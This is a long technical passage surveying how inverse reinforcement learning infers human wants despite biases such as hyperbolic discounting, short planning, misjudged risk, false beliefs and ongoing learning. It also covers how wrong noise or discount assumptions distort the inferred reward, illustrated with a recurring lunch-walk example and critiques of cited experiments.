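In Experiment 1, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and saw two earlier walks that suggested she preferred the café. One group then saw Alice's path and another saw Beth's. Both groups rated the plausibility of four explanations, chosen from the most common answers in a pilot study, on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation received the highest rating for Alice's path and avoiding temptation the highest for Beth's, ahead of alternatives such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

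Experiment 2 removed the background information. The walker might be misinformed, the two donut branches might differ in quality, and there were no earlier walks. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched properties of the model. Few explanations fell outside these categories. One person suggested that the walker hadn't known about the closer donut shop, and another that she had headed for the noodle shop and found it closed.

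For each path, the model and the judges agreed on the three most plausible of four properties. This is a coarse test, since a random choice of three from four would match a quarter of the time. Both the model and the judges now ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Evans and colleagues explain that temptation fits these paths only if the rewards lie in a narrow range, like the 8.6 to 12 in the example above. Temptation was the leading explanation only when people already had evidence about what the walker wanted and knew.

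In Experiment 3, 50 people saw the three walks with two donut lunches and judged which place the walker preferred. The café got 54% of the answers, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, which includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the usual margin for a sample of 50 would be about 14 points. The share of answers also can't be compared directly with the model's 0.59, which is a degree of confidence. If everyone were 59% sure of the café and named the likelier option, all 50 would name it. The experiment does show that people don't simply count visits, since hardly anyone would then have chosen the café, but it can't show that they share the model's degree of confidence.

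Agreement of this kind validates the model as an account of how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't show that the inferred wants are correct, because Alice and Beth are invented characters and there is no fact about what they wanted. If observers are too quick to blame temptation, a model that matches their judgements will have the same error. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at this task in simple, familiar settings, and they say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for further work. Later researchers did this by simulating Naive and Sophisticated demonstrators whose rewards are known.

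Human judgement may nevertheless be more than a stand-in for a better test. The forum post *Model of human (ir)rationality* argues that our own definition determines what counts as a bias in humans and what counts as a preference. If so, calling Alice's donut a lapse is correct partly because human judges agree. That argument is persuasive for distinguishing wants from mistakes, but it doesn't extend to ordinary facts, such as whether a walker believed the noodle shop was open, because these don't depend on what observers think.

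### Other explanations for a change of mind

The model gives each walker fixed tastes, so a change of plan must come from temptation, new information or noise. But real tastes vary from day to day. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) use a well-known snack experiment to show how much this matters. About 50% of participants chose a healthy snack when they ordered a week ahead, but only 20% did when they had a surprise chance to change the order. Researchers have often cited this as a clear case of time inconsistency.

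Strack and Taubinsky reproduce the figures with people whose preferences are consistent. Suppose that on the day they eat the snack, each person has an 80% chance of slightly preferring the unhealthy one, by 1 unit, and a 20% chance of having overeaten and strongly preferring the healthy one, by 5 units. Someone who doesn't know in advance which it will be should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If 38% of people are uncertain in this way and the other 62% already know how they will feel, the share ordering the healthy snack is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%. On the day, only the 20% who have overeaten want it. About 30% of people therefore switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though no one has given in to temptation.

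They also prove more generally that, for a choice between two options, data on revised plans can rule out a consistent person with changing tastes only if the person is certain to reverse the earlier choice. They know of no study of revised plans with such data. A one-sided pattern of reversals is therefore not enough to establish that temptation explains the snack choices, though the result doesn't make that explanation unlikely.

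Procrastination is ambiguous for a similar reason. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study someone who decides each day whether to finish a task before a deadline, where the benefit of finishing varies at random. They prove that if the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, any degree of impatience can explain the data, given a suitable distribution of benefits. This holds whether the person is Sophisticated or fully Naive.

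Even the hyperbolic curve may have another source. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found nearly the same pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when they made the tasks more complex. They conclude that much apparent impatience about money may be error in evaluating delayed payments. A system that modelled such errors as temptation might hide the earlier option from someone who only needed help with the arithmetic.

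False beliefs are equally hard to separate from wants. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent probabilities in a policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 431 unknowns (the rewards, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to) but only 30 independent probabilities. Researchers can recover beliefs when they have good reason to treat the reward as known. Rawat and Rust's example is professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win, so their choices of where to serve reveal how they think each serve affects their chances.

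### When the correct noise model is not enough

Even if a system learned exactly how the woman discounts, plans and errs, it would still have to decide which discount to use when judging her options. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difficulty with a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 for the benefits, which arrive one step after the exercise. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys, which beats staying at home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

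A Naive person buys the membership and never exercises, while a Sophisticated one doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who keeps to the original plan and exercises. They don't try to determine which of the three best describes people. Under the person's own discounting, the best policy depends on when she is asked. To get a stable answer, a system has to evaluate the rewards with consistent discounting, such as exponential discounting, or with none at all. Either choice differs from the discounting that shaped her behaviour.

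The information in her behaviour doesn't survive that change. Return to the corner where the donut shop is one block away and the café three, and suppose the system is considering two reward functions:

| Reward function | Donut, discounted | Café, discounted | Gap | Better meal without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut 6, café 10 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 0.5 | Café |
| Donut 1.5, café 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.5 | Donut |

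The gaps are equal, so with β = 1 she chooses the donut 62% of the time under both reward functions, and no number of visits to this corner can distinguish them. Yet they differ on which meal is better for her, and they would still differ under an exponential discount of 0.9 per block. The lower row's rewards are the upper row's minus 4.5 for the donut and 9 for the café meal. Her discounting shrinks both reductions to 2.25, so her behaviour doesn't change, but most other discounts would shrink them to different amounts.

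Skalse and Abate use the same device to prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any environment in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the person's actions can affect which state comes next. For every true reward function, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the person's own discount for the next step, which is 1/2 when k = 1. The theorem holds for Naive, Sophisticated and resolute demonstrators, even with unlimited data and the correct values of k and β. It is the hyperbolic counterpart of the earlier finding that two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour under one discount factor and different behaviour under another. The new point is that a system has to change the discount if it is to help someone act against her own impatience.

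An extra assumption can rule out the wrong reward functions, so the theorem doesn't imply that every system will choose one. Suppose the woman sometimes has to order her meal before she leaves home, when the donut is seven blocks away and the café nine. Under the true rewards, the gap is then 6/8 − 10/10 = −0.25, so she usually orders the café meal. Under the rival rewards, it is 1.5/8 − 1/10, or about 0.09, so she would usually order the donut. If each meal's reward is the same whether or not she orders in advance, the gap when she does and the gap when she doesn't are together consistent only with rewards of 6 for the donut and 10 for the café meal.

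That condition is an assumption about what she wants, and we can't confirm it from her behaviour. Skalse and Abate let the reward differ at every step, so in their setting a donut ordered in advance and one bought on impulse can have unrelated values. Evans and colleagues assign rewards to restaurants, which is reasonable for a walk to lunch but less reasonable if she enjoys looking forward to a meal.

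Economists rely on similar assumptions, called exclusion restrictions, under which some feature of a situation affects one part of the problem but not another. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied Sophisticated people with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting. They found that such restrictions usually identify the discount factors in principle, but that the factors are hard to estimate precisely because the restrictions don't capture preference reversals well.

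## Modelling limited planning, misjudged risk and learning

The woman could also end up at the donut shop for systematic reasons other than temptation and false beliefs. She might not have thought as far ahead as the café, or she might have avoided it because she feared it would be full. She might have misjudged where a path leads, or paid attention to the distance but not the food. Or she might be new in town and still finding out what she likes. Researchers have built noise models for all these kinds of mistakes.

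### Short horizons and partial plans

The simplest model of limited planning gives the demonstrator a short horizon. She adds up the rewards of the next few steps and ignores any that come later. On the original lunch map, with a horizon of one step, the donut shop is worth 5 and the corner −1, so she goes to the donut shop almost every time, although the café route is worth 7.1. A system that knows her horizon can infer from these visits only that she would rather have a donut than walk a block. It learns nothing about how much she likes the café, because she never considered it.

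Short planning horizons are a poor model of people whose goals are far away. If the only reward is ten steps away and the modelled person looks three steps ahead, every direction has the same value, so the model predicts aimless wandering. Real people set off in roughly the right direction and work out the details later. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this with an agent that makes a partial plan, carries it out and then plans again.

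The agent first draws a random budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it acts. Medium budgets are the most common, and the settings in the main simulations give an average of about 38 states. For each state s that it could examine next, the agent adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It then picks one at random, favouring low totals f(s):

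P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

Here γ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its plan to the last state it examined. It replans only when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The formula resembles the Boltzmann rule, but the randomness is in the agent's planning rather than its actions, so one bad search can produce a long series of wrong steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. The agent ignores the doors when it estimates distance. With a small search budget, it may use its only key on the nearest door and then find a second locked door behind it.

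### Inferring goals from failed plans

To infer a goal from such behaviour, a system must also reconstruct the plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan.

1. It starts with several guesses for each possible goal, all with empty plans.
2. At each time step, it runs the planner described above to extend any plan that has run out.
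3. It compares the state that each guess predicts with the state it observes, and reduces the weight of guesses that predicted badly.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the unlikely ones. It can also try new guesses, such as a goal close to the demonstrator's present position, or a new plan from the point where an old one went wrong.

The probability of each goal is the total weight of its guesses. Ordinary Bayesian IRL works out a policy for every possible goal before it starts, whereas SIPS plans only as far as it needs to. In the gem maze, SIPS averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for Bayesian IRL.

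In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged at intervals which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL based on the Boltzmann model. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key needed only for the blue gem. The judgements of both people and SIPS switched to the blue gem at that point. The Boltzmann model kept favouring the yellow one because it treats undoing an earlier action as fairly likely noise.

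The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of SIPS. The Boltzmann baseline had β fixed at 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which makes it treat people as nearly random. Five steps from the goal, a step towards it has a value of 0.66 and a step away has a value of 0.53, so when these are the two options, the baseline gives the right step a probability of only 53%. The inefficient paths in the main accuracy tests also came from the same planner that SIPS uses to model people. A more independent test used paths from five people. Three quarters of the way along, SIPS ranked the true goal first for 79% of the paths in the gem maze, which has three possible goals, and for 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks, which has five.

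*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of mistake to the model. At each step, the agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone misspells a word, or carry out an action it didn't plan. The length of a detour helps to distinguish a slip from a failure to plan. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys may have made a slip, but someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably failed to plan. Alanqary and colleagues also fitted the parameters of every model, including β, to the human judgements, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

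In their first experiment, 18 people judged 16 paths through the gem maze, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.87 with the full model's. On one path, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and could then no longer reach it. People recognised at once that the agent wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model, which assumes perfect planning, instead raised its probability for the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach.

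In the second experiment, which used the spelling game and the judgements of 27 people, the correlation was 0.86. When the agent stacked "paer", people inferred that it was trying to spell "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves from there. But the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans in this game. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that it did so because the agent only had to undo one or two moves. A model of random error therefore seems adequate for brief lapses, and the richer model is most useful when a mistake lasts for many steps or can't be undone.

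These experiments have an advantage over the stories of Alice and Beth because the researchers built each path around a known goal, so the judges' answers could be right or wrong. But the systems only had to choose from a short list of goals, which is much easier than inferring how much someone values each of many things.

### Misjudged risk

The planners described so far all evaluate an uncertain action by its average reward. People often don't, as the Ellsberg paradox shows. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the $10 prize is for red or for black, and no single belief about the second urn explains both choices.

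Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, explain such choices with a set P of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. The person judges each action by its average cost under the worst distribution in the set:

ρ(Z) = the largest average of Z under any distribution in P

Z is the uncertain cost of an action. If the set P contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every distribution, she prepares for the worst possible outcome. The algorithm starts with every distribution and rules some out by assuming that each observed choice was the best one under the person's own P.

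Majumdar and colleagues tested the model on ten people playing a driving game. Each player had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the car ahead randomly chose a new movement, with a 2.5% chance of slowing sharply. Just after each change, the players knew what the car was doing, so their driving revealed the costs they assigned to distance and effort. Just before the next change, they had to prepare without knowing what the car would do, so their driving revealed the risk envelope. This separates what players want from their attitudes to risk, but only if the costs are the same in both phases.

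Some players fell back before every change, while others stayed close throughout. After one minute of data from each player, the risk-sensitive model predicted the gap between the cars better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten players, with up to about 30% less error. For one of the other two, the error rose from 5.6 to 11.6 because the inferred envelope contained nearly every distribution. This failure made the two models almost equal on average, with errors of 5.9 and 6.0. In a longer follow-up with ten participants on a commercial driving simulator, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) again reported more accurate predictions from the risk-sensitive model, especially when the participant's car was at significant risk.

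The players also had to learn the probabilities from experience. A player who fell back may have been cautious or may have overestimated how often the car ahead slowed down, and the envelope doesn't distinguish between the two.

Nor can caution explain why people often gamble to avoid a loss. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) describes the usual pattern: people prefer a certain $500 to a small chance of $5,000 with the same average, but the preference flips when the amounts are losses. Cumulative prospect theory, from behavioural economics, accounts for this by distorting both rewards and probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use these formulas, given here with the same exponents for gains and losses:

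v(R) = R^α for a gain, and −λ(−R)^α for a loss

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When α is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains, and when γ is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Kwon and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The table shows the calculation for gains and for losses, using the illustrative values α = 0.88, γ = 0.61 and λ = 2.25.

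| Option | Average | Distorted amount | Distorted probability | Subjective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $100 for certain | 100 | 57.5 | 1 | 57.5 |
| 80% chance of gaining $130 | 104 | 72.5 | 0.61 | 44.0 |
| Lose $100 for certain | −100 | −129.5 | 1 | −129.5 |
| 80% chance of losing $130 | −104 | −163.1 | 0.61 | −99.1 |

This person takes the certain gain but gambles on the loss, and both choices have the worse average outcome. Majumdar and colleagues' model can explain only the first choice, because the gamble's worst-case average loss is at least 104 whenever the envelope includes the true probability. The Boltzmann model explains neither choice, and its closest fit is β = 0, as it was for the donut lunches.

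Kwon and colleagues get a noise model by putting the subjective values into the Boltzmann formula in place of the averages. In one of their studies, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. The prospect-theory model fitted these choices much better than the Boltzmann model. When the chance of red was 95%, so that stopping was the right choice, the two models fitted equally well. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) also builds prospect theory into reward learning.

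The better fit is weak evidence because Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the share of people who chose each option, then measured how closely it reproduced the same share. A model with six parameters will almost always match one number. In a more useful test, ten people built towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, and an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, it correctly predicted that people would choose the stable tower, got in their way less and helped them finish sooner. But the robot had already been given the points and probabilities, so the experiment tested whether it could predict people's choices, not whether it could infer what they want.

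Whether these people made a mistake is also debatable. The unstable tower is worth 21 points on average, only one more than the stable one, and someone may reasonably give up a point to avoid seeing the tower fall. Neither risk model shows whether caution is a bias or part of what a person wants.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world responds

The false beliefs in the noodle shop example were about the state of the world, such as whether a shop was open. A person can also be wrong about what her actions do. Suppose the woman takes a path through the park because she thinks it leads to the café, when it actually leads to the donut shop. Her choice would be a good one if her belief about the path were true.

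Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person with a form of the Boltzmann rule that calculates the value of each action from the transitions she believes in. To learn those beliefs, their system uses her demonstrations of tasks whose rewards it already knows. It searches for the beliefs that make her actions most probable, while keeping the action values consistent with those beliefs and the known rewards.

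The system needs demonstrations of more than one task. If it only had data on the woman walking to the café, a belief that all actions lead straight there would explain every step she took. Data on her walks to several known destinations rules this explanation out. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that she expects each action to have a result that some action could really produce, which helps when her beliefs are close to the truth.

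Once the system has learned the demonstrator's beliefs, it can use them to infer an unknown reward. In a simulated grid world, this approach recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while a standard method that assumed correct beliefs did not. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

In the user study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site varied, giving nine known tasks. Players crashed often, and the model that best explained their actions was one in which the game ran more slowly than it really did. Reddy and colleagues then used this model to help the players. For each action a player chose, the system worked out where the player expected the craft to go and carried out whichever action would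 take it there in the real game.

With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also took 84 actions per minute, up from 18, which let them keep the craft steadier.

The results show that the learned model is useful, but not that the players believed it. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a player's true beliefs, and they suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably benefit even a player who understood the game perfectly but had slow reactions. The system inferred only where each player wanted to go next, so the study didn't test whether it could recover a real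 person's reward function.

### Attention to some features and not others

A single β implies that people take equal care over everything they value. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and forgets to stay away from a laptop. Their model describes each path by its features φᵢ, such as the tilt of the cup, and gives each feature both a reward weight θᵢ and its own rationality parameter βᵢ:

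P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(path)), summed over all features i

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. A laptop weight of 4 with a β of 0.5 produces the same paths as a weight of 1 with a β of 2. A product of zero can mean either that she doesn't care about the laptop or that she wasn't paying attention to it. With a single β, this ambiguity only rescales all the rewards together, but with a separate β for each feature, it changes the estimate of how much coffee she would risk spilling to protect the laptop.

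Merker and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by asking the demonstrator for more demonstrations. Features that a demonstrator controls carefully vary little between demonstrations, so the system looks for features that vary a lot compared with simulated demonstrations. A language model, GPT-5.2 in their experiments, removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The robot then tells the demonstrator which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it sets a high β for that feature and a low β for the others.

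In simulations with four relevant features, the demonstrator ignored one or two of them in the first ten demonstrations. Asking about the features the system had identified generally improved the learned reward faster than asking about random ones. The benefit depended on the feature, and ignoring the height above the table did little harm because paths that were good in other respects usually had a good height too.

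Twelve people then guided a real robot arm under three conditions, in which the robot named the neglected feature, showed the path it would currently take, or gave no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the new demonstrations improved the result by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and made it worse by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions. Most of this difference came from the choice of β. Without the special β values, the result also got worse when the robot named the feature, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues used those values in every condition, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Still, once a robot has named a feature, there is good reason to assume that people are attending to it.

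Two other predictions failed. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it, the same number as preferred seeing the robot's path. The study also didn't test the hardest part, which is telling whether a person overlooked a feature or didn't care about it. The robot never had to do this because the researchers told everyone that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one.

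### A demonstrator who is still learning

The demonstrators so far have fixed habits, but someone new in town will try several places before settling on one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and three colleagues at Berkeley, studies what a system can infer from watching such a person. The learner sees the reward of each choice she makes, while the system sees only her choices and has to guess her rewards after each one.

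The first kind of learner is a no-regret learner. Her total regret after T choices, compared with always making the best choice, is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. Her average regret per choice therefore shrinks towards zero. If f(T) = √T, for example, she loses at most 0.1 per lunch on average over 100 lunches and 0.01 over 10,000. The definition doesn't specify how she learns.

The second kind is a Boltzmann learner. She follows the Boltzmann rule, but with her current estimate of the rewards in place of the true ones:

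P(a at time t) ∝ exp(βR̂ₜ(a))

Her estimate R̂ₜ has to approach the true rewards fast enough for its average error to shrink towards zero. She keeps making Boltzmann mistakes even after she has learned the rewards.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the system's guesses in three ways and ask whether the average error is certain to shrink to zero. They get the same answers for single choices and for sequences of choices, where the system guesses the values of actions instead of their rewards.

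| What the guess has to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probabilities in the Boltzmann policy | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward or value of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The guarantee for a no-regret learner has a short proof. Each day, the system guesses that the woman's favourite place is the one she chose the day before. It therefore repeats her choices one day late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most f(T) + 1.

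To prove the impossibility result, suppose she eats at the café every day. She has no regret if the café is worth 1 and the donut shop 0, and none if both are worth 0.5. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so no guess based on it can be close to both sets of values, however long the system observes her. A no-regret learner therefore reveals her best action, but not how much better it is or how she ranks the rest. If the café closes, the system has no basis for deciding where to send her.

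A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she keeps making mistakes. The system counts how often she has chosen each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula, as before. Her early, uninformed choices distort the frequencies, but their share of the total shrinks over time. The system must know β, and it can't use this method until she has tried every option at least once.

A system that knows every reward accurately will also choose well, but the bounds for finding the best action are still only conjectured for the Boltzmann learner, because the proven bound weakens when she chooses some option very rarely. The conjectured bounds would remove this dependence.

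These are theorems about idealised learners, without experiments on people, and they cover only mistakes that learners stop making with experience. If the smell of donuts still draws the woman into the shop after ten years, she is not a no-regret learner, and a system that copies yesterday's choice will keep sending her there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann learner doesn't capture limited thinking either, because she must eventually estimate every value perfectly.

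### Deriving biases from the cost of thinking

With so many separate models, a researcher has to decide which biases to include. Resource rationality offers a way to derive them from one principle, that people think only as much as is worth the effort. In its simplest form, a person uses the planner with the highest value of

average reward of the resulting policy − cost of the thinking it requires

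On the lunch map, looking one step ahead leads to the donut shop, worth 5, and looking two steps ahead leads to the café, worth 7.1. If the penalty for the extra thought exceeds 2.1, looking one step ahead is better overall. The same trade-off can produce several of the biases in this section. Alanqary and colleagues note that making partial plans is resource-rational in many cases, and Reddy and colleagues' suggestion that players plan with simplified physics follows the same logic.

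This account predicts when a bias should weaken, so it does more than rename the bias. People should plan further ahead when more is at stake or when planning becomes easier. If the woman starts going to the café after someone hands her a map, the effort of planning explains her earlier lunches better than a love of donuts does.

The objection is that resource rationality replaces one assumption about bias with others. The system needs to know how burdensome she finds thinking, and a single visit to the donut shop is consistent with her finding it very burdensome and strongly preferring the café, or finding it only slightly burdensome and weakly preferring the café. She also can't work out whether a particular lunch is worth thinking about without thinking about it, so the principle has to apply to an average over many lunches. The system therefore needs to know which situations her habits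 are adapted to. For example, a habit of stopping at the first shop may have been ideal in the town where she grew up.

The hardest assumption is about what the mind was optimised for. If evolution shaped human appetites when food was scarce, a habit of taking the nearest sugar may have been an efficient way to survive. A system that assumes the habit serves a person's present wants would conclude that she wants the donuts.

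## What a wrong noise model does to the inferred reward

No noise model describes anyone exactly, so it matters in practice how much a wrong one distorts the inferred reward. Accurate predictions are a poor test of this, because a model can predict that a smoker who wishes to quit will keep smoking and still wrongly infer that he wants to smoke. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans point out that training an algorithm only to predict actions does nothing to correct its errors about what a person wants, as long as it predicts those actions correctly.

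### Good predictions, wrong wants

The inferred reward can be wrong when the noise model doesn't account for information the person lacks. Suppose someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it. A model that leaves out forgetting can still predict the resets by assuming that the person likes resetting passwords.

Long-term plans cause a similar problem. Suppose a woman does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but if a small error in how it represents her plan makes it wrong on two days, it scores worse than the first model, which has her preferences reversed. Most records of behaviour also cover many people for a short time each, so day 100 may not be in the data.

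Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect a system with the right goal to predict details better, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam, but not safe to rely on this. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that predicted each word from the preceding ones did better than models built on trees.

They also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and the system has to infer how much she values finishing. Their standard model assumes Boltzmann rationality with an unknown β. Since delay carries a small penalty, a perfect planner would do the work on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, the standard model assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth too little to her to justify the work. When she finished on day nine, its estimate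 jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An assistant that relied on the standard model on day six might have cleared the paper from her calendar.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that better prediction can even go with worse inference. Their proof uses nine observations, which I have recast here as lunches by nine people:

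| | Café | Noodle bar | Donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three café lovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six donut lovers | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B reverses the figures for donut lovers, giving them a two-thirds chance of choosing the noodle bar and one third of choosing the donut shop. Model A makes the nine choices four times as probable. But suppose the system gives each person even odds of being a café lover or a donut lover. Only the three people at the noodle bar are then ambiguous. Model A leaves each of them at even odds, while Model B puts the chance of a donut lover at two thirds, which is the right guess for two of the three. The probability of getting all nine people's wants right is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%, under Model A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 14.8%, under Model B. (The paper has one factor of 2/3 too many in the second product, a slip that would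 reverse the result.)

Model B infers better because its error cancels an error in the prior, which assigns even odds even though donut lovers outnumber café lovers two to one. With the correct prior, Model A would infer better as well as predict better. A noise model's good or bad performance on one set of inferences may therefore be due to the prior.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to find exactly which errors are harmless. Let g be the way the demonstrator really turns wants into behaviour, and f the noise model that the system assumes. If her true reward function is R*, the system sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R that would explain it, so that

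f(R) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. "Close enough" can mean that R and R* have the same best policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that the reward inferred with f would be close enough if f were correct, and that the demonstrator never does anything that is impossible under f.

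A short lemma shows that, in general, an error in the assumed noise model f is harmless only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as f predicts a person with an equivalent reward function would. The lemma has the following consequences for the three most common noise models.

| Assumed noise model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
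|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | Fails even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions have the highest | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

The perfect-choice model links each pattern of best actions to one group of equivalent reward functions, so any change in behaviour points to a different group. If the woman who prefers the café eats one lunch in ten at the donut shop, a system that assumes perfect choice must infer that she likes both equally.

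Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model does much less damage. Suppose she prefers a café to a donut shop and a donut shop to a noodle bar, and that she picks the café 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The Boltzmann model doesn't fit her, because it predicts that she would pick the donut shop more often than the noodle bar. A system that uses it will still infer that the café is best, but it will also infer that the other two are equally good. If the café closes, the system will have no reason to send her to the donut shop rather than the noodle bar.

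That tolerance ends when a bias makes the demonstrator choose the worse action more often than the better one. This is true of the woman who gives in to the smell of donuts on two lunches out of three, and of many of the short-sighted, misinformed and tempted demonstrators in the earlier sections.

Maximum causal entropy extends maximum-entropy IRL to uncertain environments. It assumes that people maximise their reward plus α times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how varied those choices are. Such people may take a worse action more often than the best one. The driver in the earlier example can take a direct road from A to B or head for a fork that leads to two other routes. If α is 1 and the direct road is better than either of the others by 0.5, the two routes beyond the fork have a combined weight of 2, against e^0.5, or 1.65, for the direct road, so the driver heads for the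 fork 55% of the time. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that the fork is the better choice. Skalse and Abate place the robustness of maximum causal entropy between that of the other two models.

### A slightly wrong discount

All three models also need the right discount factor and the right transitions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward as a distance between reward functions, from 0 if they rank policies the same way to 1 if they rank them in reverse. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, no system using these models can guarantee an error below 0.5. The result holds for any noise model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and any environment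 in which actions affect what happens next.

The lunch map shows how this happens. The woman discounts by 0.9 per block, so the café route is worth 7.1 to her and the donut shop 5. Suppose the system knows that the donut shop is worth 5 and that β is 1, but assumes a discount of 0.89. Leaving aside the option of turning back, it will accept any reward function that makes the café route worth 7.1 at 0.89. Here are two:

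| Reward function | Home to corner | Corner to café | Café route at 0.89 | Café route at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.91 | 9 | 7.10 | 7.19 |
| Shaped | 266.09 | −291 | 7.10 | 4.19 |

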